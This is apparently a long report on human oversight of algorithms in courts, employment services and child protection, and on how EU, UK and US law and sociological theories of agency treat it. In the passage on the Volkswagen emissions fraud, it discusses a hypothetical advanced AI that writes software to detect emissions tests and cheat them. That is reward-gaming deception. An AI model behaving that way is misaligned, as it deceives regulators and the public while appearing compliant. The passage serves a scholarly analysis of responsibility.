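Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants, and some released people whom others would have detained. Angelova and colleagues used these differences to estimate the missing outcomes. The estimate depends on extending a trend beyond the observed data, though they report that other ways of extending it gave similar results.

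On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. For a judge who releases 800 people, that means about 19 more who miss a hearing or are arrested again. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm and generally also narrowed the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

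The good judges overrode the algorithm no more often than the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They were also similar to the other judges in age, politics and experience, though much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't use. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted each judge's decisions from the information on file. The good judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so something outside the file was helping them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after hearing the case of another defendant who had been released and then arrested for a serious violent crime.

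Employment services have a less simple goal, because they want both to help those most in need and to get as many people as possible into work. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) uses Swedish records from 2022 to examine how caseworkers handled these two aims. The Swedish service's algorithm recommends a support programme for people with poor chances of finding work and independent job search for the rest. Jobseekers book a time for a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they will get, so the assignment is close to random.

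Rambjer measured whether programme places went to the neediest jobseekers by looking at how many of those without a place found work. Suppose there are two places and four jobseekers, whose chances of finding work alone are 90, 70, 50 and 30 per cent. If the places go to the two with the lowest chances, the other two have an average chance of 80 per cent. If a caseworker gives a place to the 70 per cent candidate instead of the 50 per cent one, that average falls to 70 per cent. A lower employment rate among people without places is therefore a sign that the places missed those who needed them most.

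By this measure, caseworkers' departures from the algorithm lowered the employment rate by 1.3 percentage points, and only 20 per cent of caseworkers beat it. Clients of caseworkers who deviated more often also had lower employment overall. But bad forecasting doesn't explain all of this. Swedish caseworkers have to record why they depart from a recommendation. When they sent people to search alone because of good job prospects, those people found work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers probably had other aims too. One may have been balance between groups. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers offset this by giving more places to people born in Sweden. Employment then fell among the Swedish-born and didn't change among immigrants.

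Conflicting aims also appear in criminal sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, where judges began to see risk scores when sentencing people for certain felonies. The scores led to longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Youth predicts reoffending, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. These overrides are mistakes if the only aim is to reduce reoffending, but a judge might say she was applying the law as she understood it.

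This also limits what we can conclude from the Swedish result. An official can do worse than an algorithm on the algorithm's target because she is bad at the task or because she is pursuing something else. Angelova and colleagues have a stronger case for calling the overrides errors, since the law in the city they studied rules out most other aims and the weaker judges also did worse on racial fairness.

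### Child protection workers who looked beyond the score

The best result for people working with a tool comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomised trial of 4,681 child protection cases in an American county. Staff there have only minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Teams of about five meet every weekday morning, search the records, discuss each family and send an investigator in about 30 per cent of cases. In the trial, teams could consult an algorithm for some families and not for others.

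The tool gave a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. It used past welfare records that workers could already look up. Teams did not have to consult the tool, but they did so in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where they could, and they remained free to decide whom to investigate.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through hospital records, which the child protection agency doesn't control. Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams had investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall or more children with high scores.

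Grimon and Mills used notes from teams' discussions to look for an explanation of how a score could help people who didn't follow it. With the tool, teams wrote more about things the algorithm left out, such as who lived in the household and what had changed since the last report. The score may have saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving more of their few minutes for the new allegation. The gains were largest in complicated cases and in those where workers had expressed doubt. Workers may also have asked whether a visit would do any good.

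The teams also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children. Workers without the tool had investigated these children at much higher rates than other low-scoring children. Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample, so this finding needs confirmation elsewhere.

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the tool did better than either workers or the algorithm alone. The trial supports only the comparison with workers alone. The algorithm did not make decisions by itself for any group of families, because that would have been neither legal nor practical, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed.

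An override rate would be almost no help in judging this tool's value. If the agency had punished workers for departing from the score, they might have lost the freedom that made the tool useful.

### Time, blame, training and private information

Officials need time to form their own view, but minutes per case are only a rough guide to whether they have it. Polish clerks and the American teams both worked fast, but the clerks spent their minutes filling in the tool's questionnaire. The American teams' tool used existing records and needed no input from them, and five people discussed each family. None of these studies varied only the time available, so it is unknown how many more minutes would have changed the Polish figures.

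Blame affects how officials use scores in more than one way. They defer when only disagreement is recorded, as in Poland, and they may redirect their effort when supervisors can measure them against a prediction. A duty to give reasons doesn't prevent overrides by itself, since Swedish caseworkers have this duty and still depart from the algorithm. The duty probably does more harm when supervisors use the reasons against staff. An agency could also ask officials to explain a random sample of the results they accept, so that they might have to justify agreement as well as disagreement.

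There is little evidence on training. The Swiss caseworkers in 2005 had a one-hour introduction, and most of the predictions went unread. In Fribourg, caseworkers largely refused to fill in the questionnaire until supervisors made it close to compulsory, and participation settled at about 90 per cent after a training session in September 2013. Managers can get staff to use a tool in this way, but that doesn't teach them when to distrust it. Polish training materials discussed changing a profile when a jobseeker's attitude didn't match the answers given, but clerks got little encouragement to change one because the tool might be wrong.

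Private information makes overrides valuable, and it's the condition agencies can influence least directly. Every bail judge could see the defendant's file and hear the case, but only one in ten used what they learned to make better decisions than the algorithm. Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so a manager would have to follow what happened to the defendants to tell the judges apart.

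Managers could measure a score's influence more easily if officials recorded a provisional decision before seeing the score, much as caseworkers in Fribourg wrote down their own forecast before the prediction appeared. The agency could then count how often officials changed their minds, and in whose cases. A clerk with 234 clients doesn't have time to do this for everyone, but a random sample would be enough to show whether her discretion was more than formal.

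## How much human involvement the law requires

A law that protects people from automated decisions has to specify how much human involvement stops a decision from counting as automated. Courts and legislators in Europe, Britain and the United States have set different tests. An official whose discretion is mostly formal, like the Polish clerks who hardly ever changed a profile, would pass some of these tests and fail others.

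### "Solely" in Article 22

According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers many more decisions. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

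If "solely" were read literally, an agency could avoid the article by having a clerk click "accept" on every score. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful rather than a token review.

Under Article 22's three exceptions, an organisation may fully automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards. The last exception matters most to public bodies, because it allows a parliament to let software refuse benefits, provided that claimants can at least bring in a human, state their case and challenge the result. For a state, then, Article 22 mostly determines whether it must legislate before automating and what protections the legislation must contain.

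### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender refused a loan to a German applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. In its defence, it added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions. This argument is the first step of the socio-technical reply.

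In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected the defence. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. The calculation was plainly automated, and it affected OQ significantly because, according to the German court's findings, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Producing a score that plays a "determining role" in this way is itself an automated decision.

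The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the ruling rests on a finding of fact about what banks did with low scores. That finding measures how often refusals coincided with low scores, not how often the scores caused them. The court's test therefore treats a bank that would have refused nearly all these applicants anyway the same as one that refused many of them only because of the score. This is defensible, because an applicant can't find out what the bank would have done without the score, while records can prove a pattern of refusals.

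However, the test could miss people harmed by a score. In the earlier example of 1,000 benefit claims, officials refused 70 of the 100 flagged claims, and 40 of those refusals happened only because of the flag. Seventy per cent is well short of "almost all cases", so a court might find that officials didn't draw strongly on the score, and the 40 claimants would then have no rights under Article 22.

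It was also unclear whether the ruling applied to public agencies that run their own models. The judgment deals with three parties, one of which knows how the score was produced while another acts on it. An employment service that both scores and advises jobseekers can't claim not to know how its own model works, so the gap that worried the court is smaller there.

### Applications since 2023

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered this question later in December 2023, in the dispute over the national jobseeker model. It held that the model's estimates could fall under Article 22 if they decisively guided how caseworkers classed their clients, and it sent the case back for findings on whether they did. The lower court eventually annulled the regulator's ban. It had to reason about what caseworkers would do, without the record of actual refusals that made SCHUFA straightforward.

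The EU court ruled on the subject again on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must submit any claim of trade secrecy to the competent authority or court instead of refusing to answer. Handing over a formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result. This is close to the comparison that Khosrowi and van Basshuysen wanted for Eric Loomis. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

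The largest penalty under Article 22 concerns a simpler situation, in which the regulator found that nobody had reviewed the software's decisions. According to the EDPB's October 2026 notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some with persistently low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations, and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*. The decision concerns a private company and Uber has appealed it, so it doesn't settle how courts will treat a caseworker who reviews each score in a hurry.

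### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of its version with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling.

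The definition is stricter than the word "solely" alone, but decisions that meet it now face milder rules than before. The prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Otherwise an organisation may leave a significant decision to software as long as it informs people, lets them make representations and contest the result, and gives them access to a human on request. The regulator describes this as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Parliament that the change removed most people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them. A British copy of Austria's jobseeker model would probably still need explicit consent or a legal basis in the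 substantial public interest, because the Austrian model recorded whether people had health problems.

The most detailed account of "meaningful" is a draft by the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, sets out five criteria. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
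- have the ability to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take the relevant data and factors into account.

These requirements apply to every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because some people would get no check. An agency can use a random sample to measure how much its officials defer to a score, but not to replace their involvement. Under the draft, designing or building a system doesn't count as involvement, because the designers finished their work long before anyone made a decision about the person. This rules out an argument that defenders of public algorithms often use. Entering the data doesn't count either if the system then makes the decision. People may still have chosen the target and the thresholds, as the second step of the socio-technical reply claims,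 but by this standard that doesn't make the bookkeeper's refusal a human decision.

The draft counts one kind of human choice made in advance as human involvement. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and a machine only applies that rule, the draft treats the business as having made the decision. An income limit for a benefit looks similar, but a model that evaluates a person's prospects does not. The line will be hard to draw for a tool like Poland's, in which people set every point value and cut-off but the total was still used to judge how willing someone was to work.

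The first criterion is hard to apply because an official who reads each file and agrees with a good model changes no outcomes, and neither does one who has stopped reading. The draft advises keeping a record of how the person was involved, but this would distinguish the two officials only if the record showed more than that someone clicked a button.

The law demands much less of the intelligence services. Their decisions fall outside the rules on automated decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The Polish clerks had such an opportunity in every interview. This weaker test corresponds to the third step of the reply, that an official can depart from the score, while the general test also depends on what the official does. Ministers can also narrow or widen the general test by specifying in regulations, with Parliament's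 approval, which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a draft under consultation. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the regulator expected to finish it in the summer and that a statutory code would take effect no earlier than 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

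Human review has two legal functions in Britain, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and a law firm. It determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and organisations must also provide it to comply with data protection law. An agency whose officials properly review every case owes people fewer specific duties than one that lets software decide, although other public law still applies. This gives organisations a reason to overstate how much their officials do. Inside Privacy reported that the regulator found employers describing recruitment tools as decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement.

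### The score in *State v. Loomis*

American courts have approached the question through the defendant's right to due process. Loomis, whose sentencing came up earlier, argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a judge couldn't fairly rely on a score whose workings the vendor kept secret, and that a prediction based on groups denied him an individual sentence. The court ruled against him in 2016, allowing judges to consider a risk score as long as it doesn't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must also carry written warnings, including that the vendor has refused to disclose how the tool weighs its factors and that some studies question whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.

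The Wisconsin and EU courts used nearly the same words, "determinative" and "determining role", but looked for different evidence. The EU court relied on how banks treated low scores in general, while the Wisconsin court looked at the reasons one judge gave for Loomis's sentence. Those reasons are weak evidence about the score's influence, because a judge swayed by a high score can usually find an independent reason in the file and may sincerely believe that it was enough. A pattern across many sentencing decisions would be stronger evidence.

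The courts also differed over secrecy. The Wisconsin court let the vendor keep its method secret, partly because Loomis could check the answers that went into the tool. After C-203/22, a European organisation in the vendor's position would have to explain its procedure, or persuade an authority or a court that it needn't.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, when a company designs a system. It requires high-risk systems to allow people to oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include those that evaluate eligibility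 for public benefits and many used in policing, migration and the courts.

The Act, adopted in 2024, set most of these duties to start on 2 August 2026 and gave systems that public authorities already used until August 2030 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and policing, so agencies cannot rely on the 2024 timetable.

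Article 22 applies only to automated decisions, but Article 14's oversight duty also covers tools that only advise. A system on the list is exempt if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only performs a narrow preparatory task, unless it profiles people. Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, so a provider could comply fully and sell the system to an agency where nobody ever disagrees with its output.

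| Rule | When human involvement is enough | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | The score doesn't play a determining role | How often those who receive scores follow them |
| UK general rule | A person is meaningfully involved in the decision | What the official did in each case |
| UK intelligence services | A person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | The steps in the procedure |
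| *State v. Loomis* | The score isn't determinative and other reasons support the sentence | The judge's stated reasons |
| AI Act Article 14 | People can understand, disregard and stop the system | Design and instructions |

The Polish clerks would have satisfied the intelligence services' rule. They would probably have failed the SCHUFA test because they almost always kept the tool's profile, but a court would also have to consider that they chose many of the answers used to produce it. Their hurried interviews and limited training would count against them under the UK's general rule.

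### Procedures with several stages

All these tests are easiest to apply when there is one score and one decision. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) describes five complications in applying Article 22 to procedures that mix automated and human stages.

A procedure may have adequate human involvement overall but none for some people. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a grant, software rejects 700, and officials read the other 300 files and approve 100. Officials decided every shortlisted case, but 700 of the 900 refusals, or 78 per cent, had no human involvement. An agency that reports only on the final stage will say that people made the decisions.

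It is also unclear which step counts as the decision. The grant agency could call the software's work sorting and reserve the word "decision" for the officials' choice. SCHUFA has since made that distinction harder to defend, and the British regulator's draft guidance takes a similar view. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that organisations that misidentify the decision may also misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. Its example is a hospital that uses predicted risk to rank incoming patients by urgency. The ranking is itself an automated decision if no person is meaningfully involved, even though a doctor sees the patients afterwards.

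A third difficulty is deciding whether sorting has a significant effect. It may make no difference to a person officials approve anyway, but a great deal of difference to someone sent to a slower queue. If the law counts only effects that occur, nobody can tell whether Article 22 applies until the procedure is over. If it counts possible effects, the article will cover many harmless sorting steps.

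An early stage can also rule out outcomes that a later official would have chosen. A Polish clerk might have thought carefully about someone in profile III and wanted to offer a training course, but regular programmes weren't open to that profile. Unless she changed the profile, she could choose only among the options the tool had left open.

Finally, lawyers who concentrate on the last step may neglect the legal status of the earlier ones. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find a clear, fair and consistent interpretation for many real procedures. SCHUFA partly resolves this problem, because an earlier step can now count as the decision, but only if the later party draws strongly on its result. It remains unclear how to treat an early step that removes a few options and leaves an official to choose freely among the rest.

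### Two objections to oversight rules

Ben Green doubts that better definitions would help much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, stress that officials keep their discretion, or require meaningful human input. He argued that all of them assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

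His first objection is that people can't do what the rules ask of them. They often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and their corrections can make results worse or less fair. Research on overrides gives him considerable support, since nine in ten of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it. But it doesn't show that people always fail at this, because the American child protection teams seem to have used their tool well while remaining free to ignore it.

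The second objection follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it helps justify tools that agencies shouldn't be using. A legislature can approve a doubtful tool expecting officials to catch its errors, and the vendor can say that its product is only advisory. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on an official who had little chance of preventing it. In *Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin court listed serious doubts about the tool but still let judges use it, relying on their discretion and on written warnings.

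Green would move the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval. This approach suits the mixed evidence because it requires no general view about whether people can oversee algorithms. But gathering good evidence takes time and expertise, which smaller public bodies may not have.

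### Regulating the whole arrangement

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) disagree about whether humans or algorithms should decide, and *Humans in the Loop* stays neutral on that question. It makes a related criticism of what it calls the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators notice that an algorithm lacks something, such as an understanding of unusual cases, and add a person to supply it, assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both. But the combined system has problems that neither the person nor the machine would have had alone. In Fribourg, for example, caseworkers gave extra meetings to clients with short predictions, which they had not done without the tool.

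They first propose that lawmakers specify what the person is there to do, and they list nine possible roles. A person may correct errors, keep the system working when it fails, justify its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or bear responsibility. The person may also stand in for human values, slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help users deal with the system.

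Each human role needs different conditions. A caseworker who is there to catch errors needs time, information the model lacks, and feedback on how earlier cases turned out. If she is there to hear the claimant, she has to meet him and listen, and her accuracy matters less. If she is there to bear responsibility, she needs real authority, or she will take the blame for results she couldn't change. A rule that requires only "human involvement" lets an agency provide whichever role is easiest to support and claim the benefits of all three.

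They also want lawmakers to consider the setting and to borrow from the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where rules cover the design of the technology, the people who operate it and the organisation around them. They argue that policymakers should regulate the human-in-the-loop system instead of carelessly placing a human in it, and they cite the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. The final Act partly addresses their concerns by requiring the assignment of competent and supported staff, though it doesn't specify their role.

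One weakness of the engineering comparison is that a wrongly refused benefit is harder to notice than a train crash, whose causes investigators can trace. The error may come to light only if the claimant complains, so a benefits agency would have to look for its failures before it could learn from them.

### What an algorithm register establishes

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined the register of an unnamed Dutch city, particularly its entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers determine whether people are eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that encode the benefits legislation and is not a predictive model. Legal experts check the encoding. In the register, the city classes Avola as high-risk and insists that it makes no decisions automatically,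 because a caseworker has the final say.

To find out what the register left out, the researchers borrowed a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. They used the register and other documents to map the people, rules and software around Avola. In two workshops, city staff and then a group from the ombudsman's office and civil society organisations corrected and added to the map. Eight people took part in the study, none of them a caseworker, a benefit claimant or a developer of the tool.

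The register's statement shows that the city's procedure gives the decision to a person, which also settles who is formally answerable for it. This matters legally because a tool that supports a caseworker is more likely to fall outside Article 22. The statement doesn't show whether caseworkers have time to disagree with the tool. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry couldn't convey the conditions under which caseworkers decide, and suggested that they might be short of time, or reluctant to write a justification that quality assurance staff would then check. The researchers did not measure whether this happens.

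The researchers then considered hypothetical failures. In one, a government database has outdated information about a claimant, and Avola wrongly finds her ineligible. The caseworker trusts the result because the tool "implements the law" and so seems free of the biases of a statistical model. If she complains, her complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for her case. She could not learn from the register whether anyone checks other people's files for the same error.

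The register also recorded impact assessments on data protection and fundamental rights, but the entry for each was only "yes". The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, and they found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. The form also included a question about which measures of error the city used. The answer was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". De Troya and colleagues attribute this to a lack of expertise or resources, and say the contractor may test the tool more rigorously than the form indicates.

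An ombudsman's employee said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The city could offer some evidence instead by publishing how often caseworkers depart from Avola's result and how many refusals it reverses after a complaint, but it would first have to start counting its errors.

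## Theories of agency shared between people and machines

According to step 4 of the socio-technical reply, people and machines produce a decision together, but only the people act on intentions. Sociologists and philosophers have tried to make both claims precise, and they disagree about what a machine has to do to count as a participant.

### Latour's test for an actor

The French sociologist Bruno Latour set the least demanding test for agency. In the 1980s he, Michel Callon and John Law founded actor-network theory, which describes people and things in the same terms. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, quotes his definition of an actor as "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference". To apply it, Latour disregards intentions and asks whether the thing makes a difference to what some other agent does, and whether any trial would let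 someone detect that difference.

One of his examples is a door that people forget to close. The building's owner can hire a porter or fit a mechanical closer. The closer does the porter's job, but people have to pass through at the speed it allows.

Latour's test, which counts something as an actor only if a trial can detect the difference it makes, suits public decisions because field experiments are such trials. Albright detected a difference in bail decisions when Kentucky began recommending leniency, so that recommendation was an actor. The predictions that Swiss caseworkers could consult in 2005 came from a more elaborate tool than Kentucky's checklist, but they made no detectable difference to the programmes the caseworkers chose, so in that respect they were not actors. The same software could therefore be an actor in one office and not in another.

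Latour also separates intermediaries from mediators. An intermediary passes something on unchanged, so its output can be predicted from its input, while a mediator alters what it carries. Kropp and Renner (2026) argue in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* that algorithms almost always act as mediators, because they select, weigh and transform information. In Kentucky, for example, one extra point on the checklist could turn "low" into "moderate". Defenders of public algorithms often treat a score as an intermediary that takes facts from the records to the caseworker.

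Latour's test counts too many things as actors. Even a locked filing cabinet passes, because it changes what a clerk does. Schrape points out that door closers plainly can't act as people can, and finds such a broad use of "actor" only partly fruitful.

### Who flies the Airbus to Tenerife

The German sociologist Werner Rammert kept Latour's idea that things take part in action, but added that they do so to different degrees. In *Where the action is*, Rammert (2008) asks who flies an Airbus to Tenerife. The pilot relies on a co-pilot and air traffic controllers, and the airline chose the route and departure time. An engineer would add the engines, the rudder and the autopilot, which measures and corrects height, speed and direction for most of the flight. The automatic landing system sometimes restricts the pilot from intervening. Rammert concludes that researchers should study the mixed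 group of people, machines and programs as a unit, including how they divide the work.

He treats the members of this group as unequal and ranks technical objects on five levels by how active they are. The right-hand column below extends his scale to public offices.

| Level | Rammert's example | A comparable tool in a public office |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Hammer | A paper checklist |
| Semi-active | Record player | Software that adds up points when a clerk enters answers |
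| Re-active | Heating that adapts through feedback | A model that updates itself as outcomes come in |
| Pro-active | Car stabilisation | Software that approves simple applications by itself |
| Co-operative | Mobile robots that coordinate themselves | Several programs that pass a case between them and adjust to one another |

He says the ordinary vocabulary of machines is enough for the lowest two or even three levels. Talk of agency becomes useful only when the parts of a system can behave in more than one way and adapt their behavior to their surroundings.

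Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer also developed a separate scale that applies to people and machines alike. It runs from causality (having an effect) through contingency (being able to act differently) to intentionality, where people explain behaviour by goals and beliefs. A bank clerk and a cash machine that hand over the same notes are on the same level as long as nothing goes wrong. People often act on the lower levels too. Rammert estimates that only 5 per cent of what people do involves reflected intentions, though this can only be a rough guess.

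In the bookkeeper's case, the mixed group includes the designers, the ministry, the caseworker, the software that displays her category, the bookkeeper herself, who entered her own work history, and the past jobseekers whose records trained the model. The Polish case shows the benefit of studying such a group as a whole. A researcher who looked only at override rates would credit the software with nearly every profile, while one who watched only the interviews would credit the clerks who picked the answers.

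However, a tool's level of activity is a poor indicator of its power. Poland's tool was semi-active at most, yet the profile it produced determined which programmes people could use. Canada's visa software is pro-active because it approves applicants' eligibility without an officer, but it can't refuse anyone. An agency that calls its model a mere tool because the model is simple may underestimate the model's influence, even if it is right about the level of activity.

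### The Volkswagen software

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who write about the ethics of computing, give intentions a larger role. In their account, which they call triadic agency, a user who wants to achieve a goal delegates the task to a designer, the designer creates an artefact, and the artefact has the effects that achieve the goal. All three are part of the agency that produces the result, but only the people have intentions.

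Their main case is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company's diesel cars had software that used sensors to detect emissions tests. The software switched on emissions-reducing equipment during tests and switched it off in normal driving, when emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Managers had asked for a car that would perform well and meet the standard. According to the managers, the engineers realised the engines couldn't do both without more investment, didn't want to bring bad news, and added the software on their own.

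In this triad the managers are the user, the engineers are the designer and the software is the artefact. Johnson and Verdicchio don't simply add the machine's contribution to the people's, because each affected the other. The engineers' intentions gave the software its function, and the software helped shape those intentions by making it possible to pass the test without better engines.

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that the company replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to make the car pass the test without raising the cost. The AI writes software that cheats in the same way. They argue that the AI, the designer in this triad, has no intentions, so an inquiry should turn to the managers who set the goal and the people who built the AI. These people form an earlier triad, in which the AI is the thing designed. The inquiry would ask whether the managers requested an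 AI that would solve problems even if the solutions were illegal, and whether its builders asked how the company would use it. Johnson and Verdicchio think an inquiry can follow the chain back to people, however long it becomes.

### A triad with two users

Austria's jobseeker model fits the triad well at first, with the employment service as the user, its contractor Synthesis as the designer and the model as the artefact. The model is closer to the imagined AI than to the real Volkswagen fraud, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that cheated, whereas a fitting procedure produced the model's weights.

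The caseworker is harder to place in the triad. She would ordinarily be called the user, but Johnson and Verdicchio use that word for the people who commission an artefact, and they note that the end users may be different people. Their definition therefore leaves her out. This gap doesn't show in the Volkswagen case, because drivers didn't know about the software and decided nothing about it. The caseworker does decide something, since she can accept or change the category.

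Counting the clerk as a second user causes a different problem. In the triad, a single goal passes from user to designer to artefact, but her aim for one client can conflict with the ministry's aim for the whole country. When Polish clerks made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III, they were using the ministry's tool for their own purpose.

Johnson and Verdicchio could draw a second triad, as they do for the AI that replaces the engineers, but the caseworker delegated nothing to a designer and may never have asked for the tool she received. Poland's design team also included clerks from employment offices, so the same people could be designers in one triad and users in the next. A triad is enough to show that a machine didn't act alone, but not to describe an office in which people use the same software for different aims.

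Kropp and Renner object that the triad overlooks how often people behave automatically. They describe Noah, a boy in a composite case from child psychiatry, who learned to wash his hands during the pandemic and developed a compulsion. His therapists offer him a wristband that detects stress from his skin and heartbeat and prompts him to use what he has learned in therapy. His behaviour has become automatic, and the device is meant to help him choose again.

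Their objection partly undermines the claim that only people act on intentions. People don't always do so, and a clerk who accepts profile after profile in five-minute interviews may be an example. But the objection gives no reason to think that the wristband has intentions.

### Whether "agency" is the right word

Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, reject calling machines agents at all. People explain an action by its goal, as when a woman opens a window to air the room, and an event by its causes, as when a gust of wind blows the window open. An avalanche can kill, but nobody calls it a moral agent. Fritz and colleagues find the triad almost accurate but its wording misleading, because it applies "agency" to people, computers and the two together. For computers they would prefer "factor", "cause" or "actor", though "actor" would hardly help, because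 Latour uses it for both people and things.

They also discuss how people can describe one act at several levels. A man bends his finger, fires a gun and kills someone. If he says he only bent his finger, he hides what he did. A caseworker who says she only clicked "accept", or a contractor who says he only supplied a probability, may be doing the same.

Johnson and Verdicchio keep the word "agency" for technology because they think people have paid too little attention to how technology shapes events. An inquiry into the Volkswagen emissions fraud that examined only people's intentions would leave out the technology that made the fraud possible. Rammert argues that if only people can have agency by definition, we can't use the concept to distinguish a hammer from an autopilot.

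Fritz and colleagues could answer that the word "cause" keeps the software in view just as well as "agency" does, and that engineers can describe an autopilot's complexity without the word "agency". Much of this dispute is about words, since both sides agree that software affects outcomes and that today's software lacks human intentions. But the choice of word matters when people draw conclusions from it. If a minister announces that caseworkers and the system "share agency", he has said only that both affect the outcome, but listeners may think he has shifted part of the responsibility onto the system.

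### Following advice that one cannot check

Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that caseworkers need not lose their agency when they share a decision with a model that nobody can explain, because people constantly act on reasoning they haven't followed. Patients take a doctor's advice, and courts sometimes adopt another court's conclusion without examining its reasons because they feel they lack the expertise. This is a division of deliberative labour, in which some members of a group do the reasoning and others act on the result.

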